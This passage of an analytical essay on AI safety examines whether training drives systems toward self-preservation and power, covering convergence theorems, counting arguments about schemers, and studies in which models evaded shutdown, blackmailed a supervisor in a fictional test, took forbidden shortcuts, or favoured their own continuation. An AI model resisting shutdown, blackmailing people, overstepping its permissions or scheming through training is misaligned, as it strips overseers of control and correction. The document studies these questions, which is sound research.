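| Survival drive | No | Only if survival affected reward during training | Sometimes | Retargetability supports the behaviour, not the drive |

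The counting argument is harder to apply to edge detectors than it seems. An image classifier's objective depends on its labels, so one way to change the objective is to swap them. If we label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, the network's answers change but the same edges remain useful, a little like how Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach either the cherry or the apple. But if we shuffle the labels of individual pictures, most of the shuffled sets have no visible pattern to learn, and the network can only memorise them. Most rearrangements are therefore tasks that no developer would set. The useful claim is about the range of tasks that people actually give image networks, and it has to be tested by experiment rather than by counting shuffles.

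Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to outcomes, not to mechanisms such as internal search. The theorem is general enough that its two sets could be networks that search and networks that don't. But applying it this way would require finding a change of reward that reliably makes training produce networks that search where it previously produced networks that don't. Showing that many objectives require a player to leave a room isn't enough, because a network might leave the room by searching, by following a memorised route, or by some mixture of the two.

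Search could still have a selected effect in a particular network. Researchers could test this by disabling the competition between paths in a Sokoban agent during training. If the agent's losses rose and training then restored the competition, that would be evidence that training keeps the competition because of what it does. The evidence would cover only one mechanism and one task. Extending the claim to many objectives would require a varied sample of trained planners, which nobody has yet assembled.

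The survival drive needs the most care because it is easy to confuse with the behaviour it produces. Suppose engineers end a training episode whenever the robot's battery runs out, and the robot gets no more points until the next episode. A tendency to recharge will then raise its reward under many different jobs, and training will probably strengthen it, which gives recharging a selected effect. If every episode instead lasts exactly an hour and nothing the robot does can shorten it, resisting shutdown earns no extra reward, so there is no reason to expect training to strengthen it. Such resistance might still appear in a robot that plans ahead and understands that it can't deliver parcels when it is off, but then the robot's own reasoning would explain it, not its training history. The post in which Ngo and Turner had their exchange discussed these two routes, a learned drive and calculation.

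Developers may even want some self-preservation. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robot mapmaker that should avoid being deactivated. The same behaviour would work against the developers if the robot also stopped them from switching it off for repairs.

### What to call it

Ngo proposed the name "training convergence thesis" for the claim that a wide range of training environments would lead advanced AI to pursue certain convergent goals. Turner objected that many things may converge during training, so an outsider wouldn't know which was meant. He also worried that the name suggested the tendencies would persist however long training continued, which may be false. Both objections seem right. A network's loss, features and algorithm can all converge in some sense, and "training convergence" doesn't specify which property is meant.

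Turner called an action "robustly instrumental" if, in a fixed environment, it is likely to be optimal across many reward functions. The question of how this property emerges doesn't arise for optimal actions, because an action either is or isn't optimal. He accepted that this reasoning doesn't extend to claims about what training tends to produce.

Ngo pointed out that "robust" could be misread. Calling life on Earth robust suggests that it would be hard to wipe out, not that it would have arisen under many different conditions. "Robust instrumentality" might likewise suggest that an agent's instrumental reasoning is hard to disrupt. The term also sounds like a claim that such reasoning is common, whereas Bostrom's claim is about particular subgoals. Ngo thought most machine learning researchers would imagine testing robustness by disturbing an agent's inputs or state and seeing whether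 it still behaved instrumentally, rather than by changing the environment and working out the new optimal policy. Turner replied that he meant to keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function.

Turner and Ngo agreed that "training goal convergence thesis" was a better name. It specifies what is supposed to recur, and "goal" leaves open whether the trained system pursues something for its own sake or as a means. They still disagreed about replacing Bostrom's older term. Turner thought specialists could switch within a year or two if they found the new name clearer, while Ngo expected confusion because so many people had read Bostrom.

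The term "instrumental convergence" doesn't suit edge detectors, because they aren't goals. A better model is biology's term "convergent evolution", which means the separate evolution of similar traits, such as the wings of birds and bats. Biologists can say that wings are useful and that selection favoured them without saying that evolution adopted wings as a means. The equivalent claim for networks is that training on many visual tasks favours edge detectors, and this can be tested. "Instrumental convergence" can then keep its original meaning, for agents that have goals and choose means to them, which may include a trained robot but not its edge detectors.

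## How trained systems could come to pursue the convergent subgoals

In 2021, Ngo put forward the training goal convergence thesis, which starts from training environments instead of final goals. Training may produce only a few of the final goals that Bostrom's thesis covers, and it is hard to say which, because researchers know very little about how neural networks represent goals. They know more about training environments, since developers have to write each objective as code or base it on human feedback. Ngo therefore asked whether training in a typical environment would predictably lead an advanced system to certain goals.

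He saw two ways this could happen. The first is by calculation. Training gives a system some final goal, and the system works out that surviving or gathering resources would help achieve it. This is close to Bostrom's thesis, applied to a trained agent. The second is through a learned drive. Training makes survival or resources final goals because systems with such goals score better, so the system never has to infer that they are useful. A delivery robot that avoids its off switch only so that it can finish its deliveries has no reason to avoid it after the last one, but a robot with a learned drive to stay on still does.

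Ngo predicted that hard objectives in rich environments would produce drives for self-preservation, resources, knowledge and power, but he qualified this in three ways. First, training environments differ from the real world. If a delivery robot can't improve its own software during training, training can't reward it for wanting to, but it might later work out that doing so would speed up its deliveries. Ngo still expected training to reward some kinds of influence, because he thought only environments with long tasks could produce very general intelligence.

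The second limit is that training searches locally, so it is unlikely to instil a goal whose benefits never show up during training. Ngo's example is tampering with the reward signal. A system would rarely stumble on a way to do this, so training would have few chances to reinforce the goal of tampering. A system that already had the goal of getting a high score could work out that tampering would achieve it, but Ngo left open whether training would produce that goal. It might not, just as evolution didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes as widely as possible.

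The third limit concerns feedback from other AI systems. If earlier systems judge later ones and only model human judges, little changes. But they might give feedback that no group of people could, which would make it hard to say what range of environments the thesis covers. Ngo set this case aside.

### Patterns that earn the same reward

Ngo and colleagues later proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward, other things being equal. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. In later tests keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent still collected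 keys it couldn't use. This looks like a learned drive for a resource, though a mere habit of picking up keys would produce the same behavior.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more general account called the behavioural selection model. According to this model, training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system cause the selected behaviour. These patterns could be goals, habits or something else, because selection acts on them only through what the system does.

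Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters for Ngo's two routes. Suppose three patterns compete to control a robot whose battery is low. The first charges the battery because it predicts that this will help with deliveries, the second wants a full battery for its own sake, and the third ignores the battery. Each round of training multiplies a pattern's share of control by the reward it earns, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

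new share of i = pᵢrᵢ / Σ pⱼrⱼ

Here pᵢ is the pattern's current share and rᵢ is its reward. If the two patterns that charge the battery earn 9 and the other earns 3, the shares change like this:

| Round | Charges to deliver | Wants a full battery | Ignores the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 64.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 74.5% | 0.6% |

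Training nearly eliminates the pattern that ignores the battery. But wanting a full battery stays exactly three times as strong as charging in order to deliver, because both earn the same reward, so which one ends up in control depends only on their starting strengths. Small differences in reward can change this. If wanting a full battery makes the robot waste time overcharging and earn 8 instead of 9, then after 20 rounds charging to deliver is more than three times as strong as wanting a full battery.

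Gradient descent doesn't literally multiply shares, and patterns in a real network may overlap. But as in the maze with red doors, if calculation and a learned drive produce the same behaviour throughout training, they receive the same reward, so reward can't determine which one the system learns.

A system's own calculations can also affect what training selects. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has an unintended long-term goal and understands that it is in training. It might behave as its developers want because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal. Preserving that goal would be an instrumental subgoal. The behaviour would earn reward, so training would strengthen the final goal that led to it, even though that goal had nothing to do with the task.

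### Counting the goals that fit the training

In their theorems, Turner and colleagues count all the ways of rearranging an agent's rewards, but training rules many of these out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that remain. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's action was the best one for that goal in every situation that came up in training.

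In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The theorem concerns an unfamiliar situation in which one action shuts the agent down for good and the others lead elsewhere. None of the states that the agent can reach from there came up in training, so the training data don't settle what rewards they have. The shutdown state pays its reward once. A recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can return to with certainty, can pay repeatedly, though later payments count for less. The discounted number of visits is

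V = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × 1(the agent is in that state at step t) ]

where γ is the discount rate, the sum runs over steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the last factor is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot can get to a charger in five steps and come back to it every ten steps after that. V is then 0.46 if γ is 0.8, 1.01 if γ is 0.9, and 10.0 if γ is 0.99. The theorem uses only states for which V is greater than 1. The proof goes like this:

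1. Take a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown the best action. The reward for shutdown must be larger than the reward for any of these recurrent states, or the agent would do better by visiting that state repeatedly.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one recurrent state. Neither state came up in training, so the new goal is still training-compatible.
3. The recurrent state now has the larger reward and can pay it repeatedly. Shutdown has the smaller reward and pays it once, so shutdown is no longer the best action.

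As in the Pac-Man count, each goal that favours shutdown therefore gives n goals that favour avoiding it, where n is the number of suitable recurrent states. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. For nine states, that is at least 90%.

In an example with three states, a robot can shut down, stay at a charger or stay beside a shelf, and the rewards for these are 5, 2 and 1 in some order. If γ is 0.5, staying in a place is worth twice its reward. Shutdown is then best only when its reward is 5, which is more than the 2 × 2 = 4 the robot could get by staying elsewhere. This happens in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four, a fraction equal to n/(n + 1) for n = 2. If γ is 0.9, staying in a place is worth ten times its reward, and shutdown is not best in any of the six orders.

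### How likely the assumptions are

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on whether those assumptions hold. One is that no reward is negative. If a robot lost a point for every minute it was switched on, shutdown could easily be its best action. Another is that the unfamiliar situation never leads back to a familiar one, which is false for a robot that can return from a new room to the loading bay where it trained.

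The second step of the proof also assumes that the agent could not reach the new states during training. Suppose the robot could have left its deliveries and gone to a charger in the building next door. Under a goal that put a huge reward on that charger, making deliveries would have been the wrong choice, so the goal would not be training-compatible. The assumption holds if the new states are in a separate level of a video game, but it may fail for a robot that could always have wandered off.

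The theorem also requires the agent to have learned a goal. A robot that acts purely from habit may have no reward function to swap. The evidence for mesa-optimisers comes from only a few networks.

The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any training-compatible goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this assumes training teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Networks also generalise from the features of familiar cases, so an agent could learn from other requests that it should comply with a request to shut down. Thorstad adds that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly.

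The result is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose nine goals favour avoiding shutdown and one favours accepting it. If all ten are equally likely, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. If training makes the accepting goal 20 times as likely as each of the others, the chance falls to 9/29, or 31%. Training could also make the other nine goals more likely, for example if staying switched on was correlated with reward in every task. The theorem is good evidence that the training data are consistent with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't establish how often training produces one.

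### Language models and shutdown

Language models could come to pursue these subgoals in a third way, by imitating the enormous amount of human writing they first learn to predict. Much of that writing is about people who want to stay alive, and some is about fictional machines that refuse to let anyone switch them off. A model might resist shutdown by imitating such text, even if training never rewarded survival and the model hasn't worked out that survival would be useful.

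Evidence from tests is plentiful but weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 recent studies and judged self-preservation to be "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. They found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

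Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

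Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In only 7% of 1,000 runs of their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the step that would shut it down. The figure rose to 84% when they told it in advance to allow shutdown, and to 100% when they explained that shutdown took priority and how to comply. It stayed at 100% when they said they would wipe and replace the model. Even without the clearer instructions, Gemini complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the maths.

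A strong learned drive should have made Gemini resist in at least some of these cases, since the threat to its survival was just as great after the maths as before. The results fit better with calculation towards a final goal set by the instructions, because a model whose goal is to finish some maths problems has a reason to stay on until it has finished. Some researchers find this reassuring, because people can change the goal by rewording the prompt. Others reply that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts just this kind of model, one that works out again with each new task that staying on is useful.

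Gemini may also have taken the shutdown notice to be an obstacle in a puzzle, in which case it may not have been trying to survive. In 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply at once, its written reasoning considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge. After the researchers told it to allow shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but the figure rose to 89%.

In another test, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers also tested models without giving them a particular goal, and said that the replacement had the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. A calculation that survival would serve their goals explains this less well, because a replacement with the same goals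 would carry on the work. The models might have had a learned drive to survive, or might have been continuing what read like a thriller. The researchers also suspected bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up, since some models doubted that the replacement really had the same goals.

### Tests that change whether a means is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models drop a means once it stops helping, using seven realistic office and computing tasks. In each task, a model could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

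The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was useful:

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid it, official route works | 1.9% |
| Rules forbid it, official route doesn't work | 17.6% |
| Rules permit it, and it helps with the task | 8.1% |
| Rules permit it, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and mentioning existential stakes made almost none. This pattern is good evidence against a general urge to acquire resources or stay on, which should have shown up when the shortcut was permitted but useless for the task. The pattern fits calculation, and in most of the cases confirmed by closer review, the models tried the official route before the shortcut. But training might instead have given them a simpler habit of trying any available tool when the recommended one fails. Three of the seven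 tasks produced 85% of the cases, and two Gemini models produced 66%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system changes when the model is told that it is that system. In each of 1,000 scenarios, 23 models saw the test scores of an older system and a slightly better replacement, and were asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered once in the role of the older system and once in the role of the replacement. The paper measures how often a model recommended keeping the older system in the first role but replacing it in the second. This rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

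A model answering at random would score 25% on this measure, but it would also argue against its own role 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models hardly ever did so, which means the bias is real. Self-preservation may be the wrong name for it, though, because half of it consists of arguing for the installation of a system that isn't running yet. We would expect that from a model that argues for whatever role it has been given.

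Giving a model more time to reason usually reduced the bias. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. If the models were calculating that survival would serve their goals, one might expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias. The drop fits better with imitation or a quick habit of siding with one's role than with such a calculation. It isn't conclusive, because more reasoning could also help a model notice that the two cases call for the same answer.

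### Following one model through training

Comparing finished models can't show when a tendency appeared during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at different points in the later part of its training. In this part, the model learned first to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to solve problems in areas such as maths and coding through reinforcement learning, with a program checking the results. Each version responded to the same 76 written scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed behaviour such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted actions or deceiving people, with a second model as a check.

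| Stage | Responses showing such behaviour | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 75% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88% |

The rate for a larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% in the final version compared with 35.5% after imitation. If reinforcement learning generally instilled drives for survival and power, the rate should not have ended lower. But Ngo's first limit could explain the drop, since maths and coding problems offer little reward for surviving or acquiring resources. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on long tasks that do reward these things.

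It is also unclear what the scenarios measured. One asks a model organising a climate conference how it would deal with sceptics, and invites it to describe subtle steps that people might not notice. A model could give a sinister answer because the question seems to call for one. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made the model reason at greater length, more of its responses may have been cut off before reaching any plan, which would lower the rate even if the model's inclinations had not changed.

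### Self-preservation learned from text

Training on text alone can make a model argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the AI says it isn't biologically alive, then explains that a shutdown would erase the context it has built up and leave its work unfinished. Another model then took the trained models through 36 conversations about things like shutdown, replacement and lockout, and a judge scored how far they tried to preserve themselves. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model clearly argued for its own survival but didn't refuse or deceive.

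The models learned by imitating example answers that give instrumental reasons for staying switched on, such as unfinished work. A model that says it must stay on to finish its task may therefore be repeating a familiar argument rather than working out that staying on would help. Its written reasoning is weak evidence that it worked this out unless its behaviour also changes when the reason no longer applies.

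The text doesn't have to be about survival. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, and found 6,575 such sets of about 150 pairs each. On a sample of 64 sets, machine learning researchers were 63% accurate at picking out a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search was deliberate, we can't infer from the number of sets how often ordinary data has such effects. But the results do mean that a model could resist shutdown as an accident of its training data, which neither of Ngo's routes covers.

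Imitation might also explain why some models protect others. Fortune (2026) reports on research at the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from human data, because people protect their loved ones and even strangers. A drive for one's own survival wouldn't explain this behavior, and instrumental reasoning would explain it only if the other model was useful for the task.

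### Observations that would separate the explanations

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, argues that an agent that values survival for its own sake and one that values it only as a means can behave alike in most environments, so watching them isn't enough to tell them apart. He instead feeds records of an agent's behaviour into a separate statistical model and measures how tightly the parts of that model's internal state depend on one another. In small grid worlds where he set the agents' goals himself, the method identified every agent that valued survival for its own sake, but it also wrongly flagged 40% of the agents in a group he included as a difficult control.

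This method still depends on behaviour, because the statistical model sees only what the agent did. If two agents left identical records, it would give them identical scores. Its success in the grid worlds means that the two kinds of agent were already behaving differently there. A more direct approach is to put agents in situations where the explanations predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Calculation | Learned drive | Imitation |
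|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the agent has achieved its final goal | Accepts | Resists | Depends on the scene |
| A successor will pursue the same final goal at least as well | Accepts | Resists | May resist, as a person might |
| Survival never affected reward in training | May resist | Has little reason to resist | May resist |
| Training text contained no stories about wanting to survive | May resist | May resist | Has little reason to resist |

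The first two situations are easy to create with a prompt, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, run after the maths was finished, is an example of the first. But they distinguish calculation from a learned drive only if researchers know the agent's final goal. A robot that cares about all future deliveries has a reason to avoid shutdown after today's last parcel, and a robot that doubts its successor has a reason to resist replacement. In both cases, behaviour that came from calculation would look like a learned drive.

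Researchers could test why models resist shutdown by training four groups of them, one with survival stories in its training text, one with rewards that depend on survival, one with both and one with neither. They would then give the models in each group a variety of tasks. If models resisted shutdown only in the groups whose rewards had depended on survival, that would point to a learned drive. If they resisted only in the groups trained on the stories, that would point to imitation. Resistance in the group with neither would suggest that the models were inferring that shutdown would end their work, especially if they stopped resisting once they had good evidence that a successor would finish the job. The researchers would have to keep plain technical writing about shutdown in every group's training text, because a model can't make that inference without information about what shutdown does.

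Fine-tuning offers an easier test of imitation. *Existential Indifference* (2026) studies how models write about their own ending when nothing is at stake, and whether training can change how they write about it. It notes that a full test would also measure the same fine-tuned model's decisions under pressure and its actions when it can prevent a shutdown. If fine-tuning changed only the model's writing, resistance in the other two tests would probably have some other source.

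Researchers could also intervene inside a model, as Bush and colleagues did when they altered the Sokoban agent's plans. They would first need to find where the model represents the prediction that shutdown will leave its task unfinished, and then change that prediction without changing the prompt. If the model resists shutdown because of a calculation, it should stop resisting once it no longer predicts an unfinished task. If it resists just as before, the prediction was not causing the resistance.

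## Arguments that pass from one sense of convergence to another

Arguments about one kind of convergence often use evidence for another, even though none of the three guarantees the others. Suppose two rival firms each have a robot in the same warehouse. The robots share features, because they use identical networks to recognise doors, shelves and parcels, and they share an algorithm, because they plan their routes with the same search routine. But one robot's goal is to get a certain parcel to door 14, and the other's is to keep it away from there. If the first robot gives a plan's result the score U, the second gives it −U, so they rank all plans in opposite orders.

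These two robots might still share a subgoal, since both need a charged battery. But a third robot with the same features and search routine could have the final goal of being switched off by noon. It would have no reason to visit the charger if its battery was about to run out.

A shared algorithm doesn't require shared features either. Two robots can use the same routine to search their maps, even if one builds its map from camera images and the other from sonar echoes, but only the robot with cameras can encode the colour of a door.

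Robots can also adopt the same subgoal through very different mechanisms. One might run a hand-written planner that simulates its battery, while another runs a language model that reasons in sentences. Both go to the charger because they predict that a flat battery would stop their work. But the hand-written planner has no neural network, so it has no learned features to compare with the language model's.

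One kind of convergence could still be evidence for another if a further premise connects them. Most of the dispute over each argument below is about that premise.

### From shared concepts to shared values

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different systems, including people and neural networks, learn to summarise the world in similar ways. It resembles the Platonic Representation Hypothesis but offers a different explanation. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) uses the example of a tree. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't predictably affect anything far away, because noise in the intervening air wipes out their effects. The concept "tree" leaves out such details and keeps the information that matters at a distance. A system that has to make predictions with limited capacity would do well to use the same summary.

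*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which two agents can be sure of translating each other's concepts. In the exact version, a concept Λ must meet two conditions for two observations X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

The top line means that once an agent knows Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The bottom line means that the agent can work out Λ from either observation alone. Suppose a crate weighs 50 kg when full and 10 kg when empty, and two scales each weigh it with an independent error of up to 1 kg. "Full" meets both conditions, but "full, and the left scale is reading high" fails the second, because the agent can't work out the left scale's error from the right scale's reading.

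Suppose that two robots make the same predictions about the scales, and each has a concept that meets both conditions. If robot B's concept could vary while robot A's stayed fixed, each reading would reveal the value of B's concept, so the readings would give information about each other even after A's concept was known. The top line rules this out. A's concept therefore determines B's, and by the same reasoning B's determines A's, so each robot can translate the other's concept into its own.

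This guarantee is about information, so it doesn't establish everything researchers hope to find in a network. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 and noted that two quantities can contain the same information even when nobody could feasibly compute one from the other, as with some functions used in cryptography. They also objected that the results depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each reveals something about the other's. One could equally describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, and this shared information might then disappear. Wentworth agreed that there is a gap between information and encoding. He answered the second objection by arguing that the physical layout of the universe strongly favours some descriptions, but the reviewers doubted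 that it favours them enough.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns what systems represent. *Alignment By Default* uses it in an argument about what they might pursue, which goes roughly like this:

1. Networks trained to predict the world learn natural abstractions.
2. They therefore probably contain a simple representation of human values.
3. Further training on data about what people want could lead a system to use this representation to decide what to do.
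4. The system would then pursue human values.

The sense of convergence changes from shared features in step 2 to shared goals in step 3. But Wentworth doesn't treat shared goals as a consequence of shared features. He puts the chance of step 2 at about 70% and the chance that the rest works, given step 2, at 10 to 20%. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

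His low figure for the later steps comes from a problem with feedback. Suppose a supervisor rates how tidy a robot has left some shelves but can see only the front of them. The robot may have one concept for shelves that are tidy and another for shelves that look tidy to the supervisor. If the two differ in 2% of cases, there is about a 67% chance that 20 ratings will include none of those cases. A set of 500 ratings will almost certainly include at least one, and its rating will match the concept of looking tidy. The data must therefore be good enough to point towards what people want, but too poor for the system to learn how people produced the ratings. Wentworth concedes that "this window may not even exist".

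Step 2 is also ambiguous. The essay predicts a simple representation "of human values", but Wentworth later explained in its comments that he is confident only about "the inputs to human values", the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He is much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. A logging company and a conservation group can agree about what a tree is and still value trees differently. Wentworth added that almost everyone he had spoken to about the essay had missed this distinction.

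Other writers have been quicker to infer that shared concepts make AI safer. *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* lists evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis among the things that changed its author's view of AI risk, though its summary gives most weight to separate doubts about deceptive AI. One respondent pointed out that two chess players may think about material and king safety in identical terms while trying to beat each other. The respondent added that an AI could learn that people dislike some behaviour without disliking it too, and that understanding human concepts well would help an AI that was trying to deceive people.

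In the exchange that followed, a defender of the hypothesis said that its value for safety is that researchers will find it easier to interpret a network whose concepts resemble their own. This version of the argument doesn't involve the network's goals. It is close to the position of Chan, Lang and Jenner, who think that shared concepts would make alignment easier but that developers would still have to direct the AI toward the right ones.

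*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, another essay by Wentworth, supports the same reading by considering the opposite case, in which people's concepts can't be translated into an AI's at all. Developers then couldn't give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions as people mean them. They probably couldn't make it corrigible either, meaning willing to let people correct it, unless corrigibility is an unusually natural concept. Shared concepts would therefore remove an obstacle to shared goals but wouldn't guarantee them.

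### From counting goals to predicting training

Another argument moves from instrumental convergence to the conclusion that if most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, training will probably produce an agent that seeks power. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form, in which some set of possibilities contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

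The best-known example concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well during training only because this will help them to gain power later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes a version from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith:

1. To get high reward, a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can get high reward with "a very wide range" of goals.
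3. There are therefore more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, "we should expect SGD to select a schemer".

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent. Step 2 applies instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-term goal could have reason to earn reward now, so that training doesn't change its goal. The argument shifts between steps 3 and 4, from counting possible goals to predicting which ones training produces.

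Carlsmith describes this strict version but doesn't rely on it. He prefers what he calls the hazy version, which says that there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, in which training should produce a network that only memorises its examples because far more functions do that than solve new problems correctly. Solving new problems requires a fairly specific function, while a network that has only memorised can give any answer to them. For addition on a 12-hour clock, there are 144 possible sums. If training covers 100 of them, a function can give any of 12 answers to each of the other 44, so about 3 × 10⁴⁷ functions fit the training data and only one gets every sum right. Yet networks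 trained on such tasks often learn to solve the sums they haven't seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions, even though ordinary training doesn't end at them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Their parameter values were close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%.

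Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing favours any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For the same robot, "deliver parcels" gets a probability of 1% if we list it alongside 99 other goals, but 50% if the only other option we list is "anything else".

Evan Hubinger, who led the work on mesa-optimisers, agreed that counting functions is never sound but said he had never meant to do it. He would count ways of specifying a system, such as settings of a network's parameters, which gives more weight to simple functions. Suppose a network has ten switches. One rule needs three switches in particular positions, and the other seven can be in any position, so 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 settings produce it. A more complicated rule needs eight in particular positions, so only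 four settings produce it. A random setting is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the simpler rule as the more complicated one.

Counting in this way can explain why networks generalise, so the parody doesn't refute it. But if there are more than 32 of the complicated rules, together they could still take up more settings than the simple one. Whether schemers outnumber other systems by this measure is an open empirical question, and Belrose objects that nobody has shown they do. Turner, whose theorems supply the best-known counts of goals that favour power, now calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He thinks a sound argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming.

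Further evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the end of each level instead of to the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that when researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go to the coin. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new data, but training didn't produce any of them. A small amount of varied data can evidently rule out many goals in practice.

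Another commenter explained why this might not work for schemers. A schemer with almost any goal would also give the right answer on the extra levels, because it knows that a wrong answer could get its goal changed. The parody is an imperfect parallel for the same reason. A network that has memorised its training data fails when engineers test it on new examples, but a schemer would pass. The success of ordinary networks on such tests is good evidence that training favours general patterns over memorised answers, but weaker evidence about which goals a system that understands its own training would have.

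That reply assumes that the system already makes long-term plans and understands its situation, which the CoinRun agent almost certainly didn't. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that the usual case for scheming depends on such an assumption, which it calls consequentialist planning. The assumption is that training, by default, gives systems preferences in every context about what happens after the current task, and makes them plan to satisfy those preferences.

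The essay contrasts this with a weaker sense of having a goal. Suppose scientists train a rat to take three steps to a lever and press it, then move the rat six steps away. If the rat walks all six steps before pressing, it is useful to say that its goal is to reach the lever. A language model that works around a missing tool to help a user has a goal in much the same sense. But it may have no preference about what happens after the conversation, in which case it has nothing to gain by scheming. Someone could therefore show that future AI will have goals in this weaker sense and then, without further support, treat them as the long-term goals that make power useful.

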